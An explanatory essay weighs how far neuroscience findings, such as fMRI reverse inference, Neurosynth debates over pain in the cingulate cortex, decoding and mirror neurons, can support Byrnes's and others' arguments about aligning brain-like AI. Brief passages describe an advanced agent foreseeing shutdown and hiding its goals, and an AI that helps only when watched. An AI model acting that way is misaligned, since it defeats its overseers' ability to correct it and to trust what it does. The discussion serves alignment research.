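# How Much Neuroscience Evidence Can Constrain Claims About Aligning Brain-Like AI

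## Alignment arguments that rest on the brain

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, without harmful goals of its own. Most researchers in the field study AI systems directly, but some also argue from neuroscience. They point out that human brains are the only known example of general intelligence, and that most people care to some degree about others. If future AI learns the way the brain does, facts about human reward, empathy and value may show which designs would be safe.

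Brain-like AI here means an AI built on learning and decision principles similar to the brain's, whatever hardware it runs on. Anyone who argues about it from neuroscience has to infer how the brain works from experiments, say on mice or on volunteers in a scanner, and then apply that claim to a machine nobody has built. Either step can fail, and the findings that alignment researchers cite vary widely in how well they support each step.

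### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, has developed one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. He published it as a series of online posts in early 2022 and revised it in January 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes the main changes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intelligent work that people do.

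The argument starts from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives a score for what happens, and changes its behaviour so as to score higher. The rule that fixes the score is the reward function. In the model-based variety, the system also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to compare plans before it acts. Byrnes's reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, one that AI researchers have yet to invent.
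2. Its reward function sits mainly in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.
3. All human desires, including the desire for justice and compassion for strangers, come directly or indirectly from that reward function.
4. A brain-like AI will also have a reward function, and its programmers can write whatever they want there.
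5. If they write the wrong thing, the AI will be indifferent to whether people live or die.

Byrnes's claims about where the reward function is located and where human desires come from belong to neuroscience, and experiments could prove them wrong. His claims that programmers can choose the reward function, and that a bad choice would lead to an indifferent AI, are about algorithms, and no brain scan could settle them. His claim that the brain runs model-based reinforcement learning belongs to both fields, because it applies a description from computer science to a biological organ.

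Byrnes's case for tracing every desire to the reward function is mixed in the same way. He observes that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. This bears on people only if the brain is already known to be an algorithm of that type. He also appeals to Hume's law, the thesis that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, and grants that not everyone accepts it. His evidence from actual brains is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. He says he expects the same to hold for humans.

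In the third post of the series, *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. In his view it starts life without useful content, though many researchers dispute this. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives and sends reward signals to the rest of the brain. On this account, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery but want different things because different signals train it.

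Byrnes then asks which drives a brain-like AI would have by default. Developers will include some, such as curiosity, because the system probably can't learn anything without them. They will leave out social instincts unless someone first discovers how those instincts work and then persuades developers to include them. They will instead add drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. To show that intelligence does not require social instincts, Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. Personal acquaintance is weak evidence, but a single capable person who truly lacked these drives would be enough to show that capability does not depend on them. It is hard to establish that such a person has always lacked the drives and does not simply override them.

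This warning depends rather little on neuroscience. Byrnes makes the same point about reinforcement learning agents in general. When such an agent misbehaves today, its programmers switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. This stops working once an agent plans well enough to foresee being switched off and work around it, for instance by hiding its goals. That requires skill at planning, whether or not the agent's design draws on the brain.

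Neuroscience matters much more to Byrnes's proposed remedy. He hopes that researchers can reverse-engineer the circuits behind human social instincts and build an edited version into AI. The plan works only if such circuits exist, are simple enough to understand, and produce kindness when attached to a different learner. He also wants a research field of "reward function design", because reinforcement learning researchers have put far more effort into maximising reward functions than into asking what they should contain.

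### Two other uses of the brain

Byrnes mostly asks where human motives come from. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) has a broader scope. In this roadmap, fifteen researchers, many of them neuroscientists, examine eight ways brain research might make AI safer, including copying the robustness of human vision, training AI on recordings of brain activity, and simulating whole brains in biophysical detail. For each proposal, they ask which risk it would reduce and whether anyone could carry it out with present tools.

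Proponents of these arguments recommend copying only selected properties of the human brain, such as perception that stays reliable under unfamiliar conditions or the capacity to cooperate and to work out what others think. People also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of the whole brain would reproduce those tendencies. Selective copying assumes that the brain is built in a way that allows the good properties to be separated from the bad ones. If the same circuits underlie loyalty to friends and hostility to outsiders, this will be harder than it sounds.

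The roadmap summarises Byrnes's proposal for neuroscientists but does not evaluate it separately, because Mineault and colleagues see it as overlapping with other proposals in the document. They add that neuroscientists know the reward pathways for food relatively well, while those for affection, parental care and social recognition remain poorly understood. These social pathways are the ones Byrnes would most like to copy.

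*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes using knowledge of the brain to improve an AI's initial assumptions about human values. The AI would learn what people value by watching what they do, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. It must start with rough assumptions, and it may do harm while it is still learning. Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't understand what else the pet means to the family. A system that starts with more accurate assumptions needs fewer observations, so it has fewer chances to make such mistakes.

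They based the starting assumption on affective neuroscience, which tries to link the emotions mammals share to the brain structures that produce them. They informally split human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural history. The mammalian part follows the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who listed seven emotional systems: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The AI would start with something like that list and learn the rest by observation.

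An error in the neuroscience would do less damage here than in Byrnes's plan. A learner with a somewhat wrong first guess can correct it from experience, provided the guess has not ruled out the truth altogether, though it will need more observations and might have a few accidents. Experience does not correct a wrongly copied drive in a reward function, because the system learns to satisfy the drive as written.

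### The call to replicate first

The same group soon worried about the reliability of the research it depended on. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, noted that systematic checks had found strikingly low rates of reproducibility in several sciences. They argued that knowledge about human values should be verified before it shapes the design of powerful machines. Since nobody can repeat every study, they proposed starting with the "linchpin" results, on which confidence in a whole body of work depends. Researchers would nominate candidates on an open platform and debate them, if necessary through the Delphi protocol, in which experts give judgments over several rounds until they converge.

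The first candidate that Sarma and colleagues name is a debate that could undermine their own earlier proposal. Scientists disagree about whether emotions are inherited programs that evolution has conserved, as Panksepp thought, or whether people largely construct them through social inference. Sarma and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that the literature on inherited programs may rest on questionable interpretations of studies that do not generalise well. If Barrett is right, Panksepp's list of seven systems is a poor starting point for an AI. Sarma and colleagues also name research on experienced meditators, and models in which an infant's long dependence on caregivers shapes its sense of self.

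They saw that replication would suit only part of this material. A dispute over what emotions are may continue no matter how many times laboratories successfully repeat an experiment. They suggested workshops and special issues of journals for such disputes.

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) followed up the group's call for replication in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. They described replication as the most immediate next step and announced a project to collect candidate studies on the Open Science Framework, a public platform for sharing research. The project does not appear to have produced any replications. Six years later, Mineault and colleagues credited the group with a prescient synthesis of neuroscience and AI safety, but the projects they recommend to funders are for new recordings, tools and simulations, with no programme to recheck old findings.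 *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* has since proposed a dedicated replication team, but for AI safety's own empirical papers, which it says nobody had checked systematically either.

There is no list of verified neuroscience findings that alignment arguments depend on. An alignment researcher who wants to use a finding about the brain has to rely on whatever evidence neuroscientists have gathered for their own purposes.

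### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the evidence about people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It is the only available method that covers the whole brain in healthy volunteers who can follow instructions and answer questions. But it measures neural activity indirectly, and each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. An fMRI study can show that activity in a region rises when people do a task, but not that the activity produces the behaviour. When two tasks raise activity in the same spot, they may also be activating different neurons within it. Patterns spread over many measurement points are less affected by the averaging, and researchers can use them to test whether the brain treats two pictures as similar.

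Researchers can use electrodes and microscopes to record individual neurons and establish what makes each one fire, how strongly, and when, with good time resolution. Coverage has grown quickly. Mineault and colleagues mention a report of up to a million neurons imaged at once in mice, and nearly complete recordings of the nervous system in a small worm and in zebrafish. Recordings of individual neurons are rare in humans, and most come from patients who have electrodes in place for medical reasons. Even a detailed recording shows only correlation. For example, a neuron may fire whenever a reward arrives without contributing to what the animal learns from it.

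Brain damage is the main source of causal evidence about the human brain. If people lose an ability after a stroke or an operation destroys a region, the ability depended on that region, or at least on nerve fibres that ran through it. This evidence is hard to interpret because strokes cross anatomical borders and patients are few. Other regions may also take over some of the destroyed region's work in the months that follow, so an ability that survives the damage may still have relied on that region before.

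Researchers can alter brain activity in animals with more control than accidental brain injuries allow. In optogenetics, they genetically modify chosen neurons to respond to light, then switch them on or off while the animal goes about its normal activities. They can also use weak electric currents or heat for similar purposes. If mice start to groom their young when a light activates certain cells and stop when another light silences them, those cells clearly play a part in grooming, but it is less clear what part. Artificial stimulation often activates many cells at once and more strongly than natural signals do, and researchers cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the animal now wants to care for its young or has merely begun a sequence of movements.

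A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the contact points between them. Researchers have completed connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the larval and adult fruit fly. No whole-brain map of a mammal existed when Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024. A connectome is useful for ruling out signal routes, because a signal can't travel through synapses from one group of cells to another if no chain of synapses leads there. It is less useful for showing what a circuit does, because the same wiring can behave differently depending on the strength of the synapses and on chemicals that spread between cells.

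Human compassion, morality and long-term goals matter most to alignment arguments, but the evidence on them comes largely from brain scans and a limited number of patients. The precise causal experiments have been done on mice and flies.

### When a finding constrains a claim

Alignment researchers often say that neuroscience "constrains" what one may believe about AI. The word has a useful exact meaning. A finding constrains a claim only if the finding would be less expected were the claim false. Probability theory puts this as a rule for updating odds:

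odds after the finding = odds before × (probability of the finding if the claim is true ÷ probability of the finding if the claim is false)

The fraction in the brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an experiment would produce a certain result 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 8 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 10, and observing that result raises the claim's probability from 50 to about 91 percent. If the result would occur 60 percent of the time even with the claim false, the ratio is 1.33 and the probability rises only to 57 percent. The result is "consistent with" the claim in both cases, so that phrase conveys little about how strongly the result supports the claim.

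Mineault and colleagues report that AI models trained to predict the next word are good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to podcasts. But a model trained to translate German into English predicted the activity equally well, although the listeners spoke only English. A good match was therefore likely whether or not the brain works by predicting the next word, so the match is very weak evidence that it does.

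Any finding used in an alignment argument raises three questions. The first is whether it is reliable, meaning that another laboratory would get it again with new subjects. If loose statistics could have produced the result without any real effect, its likelihood ratio is close to one from the outset. The second is whether the finding shows the function attributed to it, or whether a rival explanation would predict the same data. The third is whether it transfers to an artificial system. The replication programme that Sarma, Hay and Safron had in mind would mainly have addressed reliability.

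Evidence about the brain weakens more than people tend to assume when it is applied to AI, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The finding above favours a claim about the brain by a ratio of 10, with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.08 if it is false. Suppose that this brain claim has a 60 percent chance of being true if a related claim about AI is true, and a 40 percent chance if the AI claim is false. Suppose also that the finding bears on the AI claim only through the brain claim. The finding then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.512 if the AI claim is true, and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.368 if it is false. The ratio for the AI claim is therefore only about 1.4, and even a perfect neuroscience experiment could not raise it above 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5.

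Byrnes partly avoids this loss by defining brain-like AI as AI that uses the brain's principles of learning, so whatever is true of those principles is true of the AI. The definition does not cover human drives, and he says a brain-like AI would lack our social instincts unless somebody deliberately installed them. Facts about how those instincts work therefore describe what developers might copy, but do not predict what an AI will be like if nobody copies them.

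### The objection from language models

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are language models, which acquire most of their abilities by learning to continue human text. No one designed them after the hypothalamus or the cortex. A critic can fairly object that evidence about the brain bears directly only on a design that may never exist, and not on the systems people use. Byrnes cannot answer that the two kinds of system are much alike, because in the January 2026 revision he calls language models and reinforcement learning agents profoundly different classes of algorithm and warns against extrapolating from one to the other.

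He answers that AI development will not stop at language models. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI within 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. Part of his reason is that language models in January 2026 were, in his view, far from able to found a company and build it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Nor, he wrote, could billions of them left alone for thousands of years develop language, science and an economy from nothing, as human societies did. He thinks they have these limits because they learn mainly by imitating human output, and so cannot really figure things out beyond what humans have already covered. In his view, imitation is also why they tend to follow instructions in a common-sense way.

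Evidence from the months since counts against that last claim. Language models have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, and a proof that no human had found is difficult to describe as imitation. But success in mathematics is little evidence either way about the company test, because a proof has a definite end and a computer can check it, while a business takes years of work toward a shifting goal, with no such checker.

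Elsewhere Byrnes describes the missing ability as learning a new system or domain on the fly. He concedes that it is hard to name a task that tests for this, since the AI may already know how to do any given task. That makes the claim difficult to refute. If a sceptic can attribute every success to prior knowledge, successes are weak evidence against the claim, and an occasional failure should likewise be weak evidence for it. Withholding a subject from the training data, a possibility he mentions, would be a fairer test.

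Even if he is right that language models lack something essential, it does not follow that brain-like AI is remote. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the common argument that AGI must be far off if it needs a "new paradigm" by saying that this depends on how new the paradigm has to be. The essay lists discoveries that led to present models, including modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer architecture in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Developers got from each of these to the next in two to seven years, which is a reason not to dismiss brain-like AI as distant. But the argument from neuroscience also requires the next discovery to resemble the brain, and this history gives no reason to think it will.

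The two kinds of system also differ less sharply than Byrnes suggests, because developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The more they rely on it, the more his warnings about badly chosen reward functions apply to existing systems. But those warnings rest on his argument about algorithms, and would hold just as well if he were wrong about the hypothalamus.

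## Reading mental processes from active brain regions

Brain scans are a main source of evidence on how the human brain produces compassion and values, but a scan shows only where activity rose. To learn what people were thinking or feeling, researchers often look up what the same region did in earlier studies. If it was active when people received money, and it is active again when they help a stranger, researchers conclude that helping felt rewarding. This is called reverse inference because they infer a mental process from activity in a brain region associated with it. In forward inference, they start with a mental process and identify the regions that become active during it.

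### The argument and its repair

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found reverse inference all over the discussion sections of fMRI papers, his own included. He set it out in three steps:

1. In the present study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people engaged in mental process X.
3. Therefore people doing task A were engaging in process X.

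The conclusion does not follow, because other processes may activate region Z too. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. For example, a cloudy sky does not prove that it is raining, even though rain always comes with clouds. The argument would be valid only if region Z were active whenever people engaged in process X and at no other time.

Two of Poldrack's examples concern reward. In one study, volunteers could punish people who had cheated them in an economic exchange. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another group scanned rats and found that the striatum was more active while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. They concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Both conclusions may be true, but the striatum also takes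 part in movement and habit learning, so its activity cannot establish either.

Poldrack's repair was to treat activity as evidence that changes a probability. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

P(X given activity) = P(activity given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(activity given X) × P(X) + P(activity given no X) × P(no X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task engages process X before anyone looks at the scan. Selectivity is how much more often the region is active when people engage in X than when they do not. The Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, measures selectivity as P(activity given X) divided by P(activity given no X). If rain falls on 20 percent of days, 30 percent of days are cloudy and every rainy day is cloudy, then clouds raise the probability of rain from 20 to 67 percent, which makes them useful evidence but not proof.

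Poldrack never rejected reverse inference outright. Florian Hutzler argued that it is less problematic than Poldrack had suggested. Poldrack (2013) objected to that framing in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* and quoted his earlier paper to show what he had said.

### A language region in numbers

As an example, Poldrack used the BrainMap database to ask how well activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long tied to language, predicts that people are using language. In September 2005, the database held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Poldrack counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a 20 mm wide cube around a point in Broca's area.

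| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 percent). The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. Activity in one of the best-known language regions is therefore weak evidence that a person is processing language.

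With a prior of 0.5, the activity raises the odds from 1 to about 2.3 and the probability to 0.69. With a prior of 0.2, it raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.56 and the probability to only 0.36. Someone who thought language was unlikely before seeing the activity should still think so afterward. Priors are usually low, because researchers use reverse inference mostly when the task was not designed to engage the process in question.

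A lack of activity would give them even less information. The papers reported no activity in the cube in 81 percent of the language comparisons and 92 percent of the others. Inactivity therefore has a Bayes factor of about 0.88, which lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The probabilities below follow from his Bayes factors.

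| Width of cube | Bayes factor | From a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Smaller regions are more selective, but a small cube also includes fewer studies, so its factor is less certain. In a standard atlas, Broca's area has a volume of about 20,000 cubic millimetres, which is between the volumes of the 20 mm and 40 mm cubes. When an author attributes a process to a whole anatomical region, the evidence is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

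Another weakness is that BrainMap sorted studies of cognition under headings such as attention, language, memory and reasoning, which are far broader than the processes psychologists argue about. Poldrack thought powerful reverse inference would have to wait for a cognitive ontology, an agreed and detailed list of mental processes. An alignment argument about loyalty or compassion would need a database whose compilers had consistently labelled studies for those categories.

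Researchers can also raise the prior with behavioural evidence. Poldrack mentions work by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas and inferred from the active regions that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of an act such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to condemn it, while the pattern reversed in less personal dilemmas. Greene's group took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If that interpretation is right, the response times are evidence of emotion in addition to the scans.

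### Pain in the cingulate cortex

In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and three colleagues introduced Neurosynth, software that makes this kind of estimate across the whole brain. It collects the coordinates of reported activity and the frequently used words from thousands of published papers, then calculates which words are associated with activity at each point.

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used it on a region whose function is much disputed. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, just above the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Researchers have reported activity there during pain, effortful thinking, conflict between possible responses, and attention to whatever stands out. Lieberman and Eisenberger accepted that all of these activate the region, but argued that researchers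 can reliably infer only pain from its activity.

They compared four words at eight evenly spaced points along the region. Of the 10,903 studies then in the database, 410 matched "pain", 531 "executive", 246 "conflict" and 222 "salience". For each word at each point, they used a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence that an association exists at all. The score for "pain" passed their threshold at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. Wherever "pain" passed, its score was significantly higher than those of the other three words.

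In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015) objected that a z-score is the wrong measure because it grows with the amount of data as well as with the strength of the association. Similarly, a drug trial with 3,000 patients can produce a more significant result than a trial of talking therapy with 100, even if the therapy works better. When Yarkoni ranked words by the estimated strength of the association, a word other than "pain" came first at most points in the region. At one of these points, "experiencing" scored 86 percent, "pain" 82 and "empathic" 81.

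Lieberman and Eisenberger avoided these percentages because words with few studies behind them tend to get extreme values. Yarkoni agreed that this was a problem but thought the remedy was to withhold judgment on rare words. He also compared pain directly with other topics. Pain activated the region more often than emotion or touch did, but not detectably more often than salience, fear or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. Those comparisons had too little statistical power to show that the topics are equal, but they do show that Neurosynth could not support the claim that pain activates the region more often than any other topic does.

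A score of 82 percent is also easy to misread, because it is the probability that a paper reporting activity at that point would use the word "pain" if half of all papers used it. Neurosynth sets this 50 percent prior for every word so that common words do not swamp rare ones, but only 3.8 percent of papers actually used "pain". A Bayes factor of about 4.6 raises 50 percent to 82 percent, but it raises 3.8 percent to only about 15 percent. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves warned readers not to take such a score as the chance that an activation came from a pain study.

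Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, arrived at a similar figure in *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). They chose a point that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain, and identified 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it. Wager's laboratory sorted the first 240 of these studies by topic, using their titles and abstracts. Twelve percent were about pain, half were about cognition, and a fifth were about social and emotional processes.

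The 12 percent figure shows that activity there does not justify concluding that a person is probably in pain. It is a weaker measure of selectivity, because it depends on how many pain studies scientists have run. A topic that makes up 12 percent of the whole literature will also make up about 12 percent of the studies that report activity at an unrelated point. Pain seems to make up much less than that. If its true share is near 3.8 percent, the 12 percent figure implies a Bayes factor of about 3.5, which makes activity there moderate evidence of pain. This estimate is rough, since one figure comes from counting words and the other from sorting studies by hand. But it fits what Yarkoni accepted from the start, that part of the region has a relatively strong association with pain. He objected to the further claim that the region has no comparable association with anything else.

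The right prior for an actual volunteer depends on the task, rather than being fixed at 50 percent or 3.8 percent. If the volunteer's hand is on a painfully hot plate, pain is already very likely and the scan adds little. If the volunteer is reading about a stranger's bad luck, pain is improbable before the scan, and a Bayes factor of 4 or 5 will not make it likely.

Lieberman and Eisenberger defended their paper on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni replied on 14 December 2015. Later opinion went against Lieberman and Eisenberger. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a 2018 review, describes activity in the region as largely unselective for pain, though the review relies on the same hand count. Recordings from single neurons are better evidence. Wager and colleagues cite studies in which neurons in the region respond to attention, expected reward, movement and other things, and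 say that only a small minority of its roughly 550 million neurons respond to pain.

Yarkoni also pointed out that any database of this sort is biased toward mental states that are easy to produce in a scanner. A heated device on the skin reliably causes pain, but emotion researchers mostly show people pictures, and few volunteers report feeling much. Even if a region played the same part in pain and in emotion, pain studies would report activity there more often because their stimulus was stronger. Compassion and moral concern are also hard to evoke in a scanner, so databases probably understate how widely these states engage the brain.

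### Choosing between named hypotheses

Poor selectivity matters less when there are only a few possible explanations. Del Pinal and Nathan argued in 2013 that reverse inference can help researchers choose among competing hypotheses, even when their models are only partly worked out, and that it does not require every mental function to have its own brain region. In an invented example, a region is active in 60 percent of tasks involving memory, 60 percent of those involving pain and 10 percent of those involving mental imagery. Activity there is a poor marker of memory in general, but if a task can involve only memory or imagery, the activity is six times as likely if the task involves memory. This inference depends on a complete list of candidates. If the task could also involve pain, the activity would not help researchers distinguish pain from memory.

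Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, described a method that needs no selective regions. Researchers find two experimental conditions that involve different mental processes according to one theory but not according to its rival. If the two conditions produce different patterns of activity, rather than more or less of the same pattern, the result favours the theory that predicted a difference.

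His example was recognition memory. Some psychologists think that recognising a word depends on a single quantity, the strength of the memory. Others distinguish recollecting the occasion of seeing it from merely finding it familiar. Henson and colleagues scanned volunteers who said whether they remembered seeing each word or just knew that they had. An area in the posterior cingulate cortex, toward the back of the brain, was more active for remembered words, and an area in the right frontal lobe was more active for known ones. Each area was also more active for those words than for new ones. If recognition depended on a single quantity, activity in the two areas should have risen or fallen together, so the result seemed to favour two kinds of memory.

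A follow-up experiment changed the interpretation. This time volunteers rated their confidence, and the frontal area was most active when they were unsure, whether they had called the word old or new. The activity probably reflected checking a doubtful answer, so the single-strength theory could be kept if a checking stage were added. Henson's method had correctly shown that the conditions involved different processes, but it could not identify them. Used on altruism, the method might show that helping a friend and helping for reputation differ in the brain, but it would not identify either one as love.

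### Decoding patterns of activity

Many researchers now decode patterns of brain activity rather than rely on single regions. They scan people in known conditions, train a machine-learning program called a classifier to tell the patterns apart, and test it on scans not used in training. The patterns may cover thousands of voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*, a 2014 review, presents decoding as a step towards "principled reverse inference".

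Classifiers can decode some mental processes from brain activity with high accuracy. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* discusses an experiment by Kamitani and Tong in which people saw two overlapping sets of stripes and attended to one of them. A classifier identified which one from activity in the visual cortex with nearly 80 percent accuracy. Wager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell painful heat from harmless warmth, and it correctly identified 93 percent of the painful cases (sensitivity) and 93 percent of the harmless ones (specificity). Other results are much weaker. One group decoded whether people were about to add or subtract, four seconds before they were aware of having decided, but with only 59 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

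Weiskopf, a philosopher at Georgia State University, accepts that decoding works as prediction. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, from functional reverse inference, in which the activity's function is to produce the process. A blood test can reveal diabetes by measuring a substance that does not cause the disease. Similarly, one group of neurons may carry out a mental process while another merely becomes active alongside it, and a classifier can use either group's activity to detect the process.

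Weiskopf has three reasons for doubting that decoding supports functional claims. The first is that classifiers use whatever information is available. If two tasks call for different button presses, a classifier may tell them apart by activity in the motor cortex, even though the button presses are unrelated to the thinking under study. *What Decoding Can't Do*, a short summary of his case, mentions a study that decoded reinforcement, the brain's response to winning and losing, from 30 percent of all voxels. Few people would conclude that nearly a third of the brain functions to process reward.

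His next reason is that a classifier's map of important voxels can be unstable. In one study he cites, the settings that gave about 72 percent accuracy produced maps with no correlation from one run to another. Settings that raised the correlation to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 50 percent. A map can also mislead because a voxel that carries no information about the task may get a large weight if it helps the classifier cancel noise in an informative voxel.

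The remaining objection is that classifiers can't establish causes. They learn which patterns of brain activity go with which labels, and they work equally well whether the activity causes the mental state or results from it. Greater accuracy would not remove this objection, because activity can be a perfectly reliable sign of a mental state without causing it.

A more practical limit of decoding is that classifiers may not generalize. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017), there was still little evidence that classifiers trained on a narrow set of tasks would work at other research sites, with other experimental designs or on other groups of people. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022), which pools data from many studies, still described decoding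 as a hoped-for basis for reverse inference.

In *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, the announcement of a talk, the philosopher Adina Roskies (2025) holds that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and that forward inference is more problematic than people have recognised. She links both to the problem of cognitive ontology and suggests that artificial neural networks could help with it. Her concern about forward inference is reasonable, because a researcher who says that reward activates the striatum has assumed that the task produced reward, that the control task did not, and that "reward" names one process. If any of these assumptions is false, every later inference that relies on the study will be affected, and a better decoder trained on the same labels will learn the same error.

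Some alignment proposals do not depend on functional claims. For example, training an AI on brain recordings requires the recordings to carry useful information, wherever it comes from. But Byrnes's plan to copy the circuits behind social instincts requires knowing which circuits produce them, and decoding cannot show that.

### When a "reward area" is active

Outside the laboratory, people often make reverse inferences without any numbers. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote press claims about how voters responded to pictures of American presidential candidates. According to one claim, pictures of Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". Broca's area is part of the inferior frontal cortex, so going by Poldrack's own example, someone could just as well have concluded that the voters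 were thinking of words.

In a hypothetical example of this error in alignment writing, an author reports that volunteers who gave money to a stranger had activity in the ventral striatum, a "reward area". The author concludes that humans find generosity rewarding in itself, and that a brain-like AI with a similar reward function would be generous too.

The author might support the first step with Neurosynth. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of a point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the word "reward" has a z-score of 5.39. The score is strong evidence that the point is associated with reward, but it does not measure how strong the association is and cannot validate inferring reward from activity there.

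Even if a brain region were active only during reward, its activity would give the author's main claim little support. People may give because they value the stranger's welfare, or because they have learned that generosity brings approval. Both motives would make giving rewarding. Suppose the region is active in 60 percent of people with the first motive and 55 percent of people with the second. The Bayes factor is then 1.09, so activity raises the probability of the first motive from 50 percent to only 52 percent. The difference matters for alignment because an AI that helps people only for approval may stop when nobody is watching.

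The word "reward" is also ambiguous. In a brain-imaging paper it can mean pleasure, money or the expectation of a benefit, while in reinforcement learning it means the score that the reward function assigns. Byrnes places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so even on his theory, activity in the striatum could reflect something the person has learned to value.

Behaviour would often be better evidence. Yarkoni, in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, recommends observing and interviewing iPhone users to find out whether iPhones are addictive. To learn why people give, an experimenter could make some gifts anonymous and others public. If people give much less anonymously, approval was probably a large part of the motive, even if the striatum was active in both cases.

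## Empathy as shared brain activity

A popular explanation of kindness is that people represent others' feelings partly with the same brain activity as their own. On this view, watching someone burn a hand hurts the observer a little, which is why the observer helps. Some AI researchers have drawn on this idea in designing AI. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to process statements about others more like statements about the models themselves, hoping to make them more honest.

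The evidence includes scans of people who had performed extreme acts of altruism, which showed unusually high overlap between brain activity related to themselves and to others. The overlap was in the anterior insula, the front part of a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain. People with psychopathic traits showed unusually low overlap in response to pain. Both findings are correlations, and caring may cause the overlap rather than result from it, since someone who cares about a stranger probably attends more closely to the stranger's pain.

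### Mirror neurons

The idea that empathy involves shared brain activity began with research on movement. In 1992 di Pellegrino and colleagues described neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques, an area that helps plan movements. The neurons fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched another individual do so. Researchers later named them mirror neurons. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some respond only if the observed act exactly matches the performed one, such as a grip between thumb and index finger, while others also respond to similar acts, such as a whole-hand grip.

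In 1995 researchers used magnetic pulses to show that when people watch an action, the muscles they would use for it become easier to excite. In 2010 Mukamel and colleagues reported neurons in surgical patients that responded both when the patients made a grasping movement or facial expression and when they watched someone else make one. So there is good evidence that mirror neurons exist in monkeys and people, but scientists disagree about what they do. Enthusiasts claimed that they underlie empathy, speech and the understanding of intentions, and that faulty ones cause autism.

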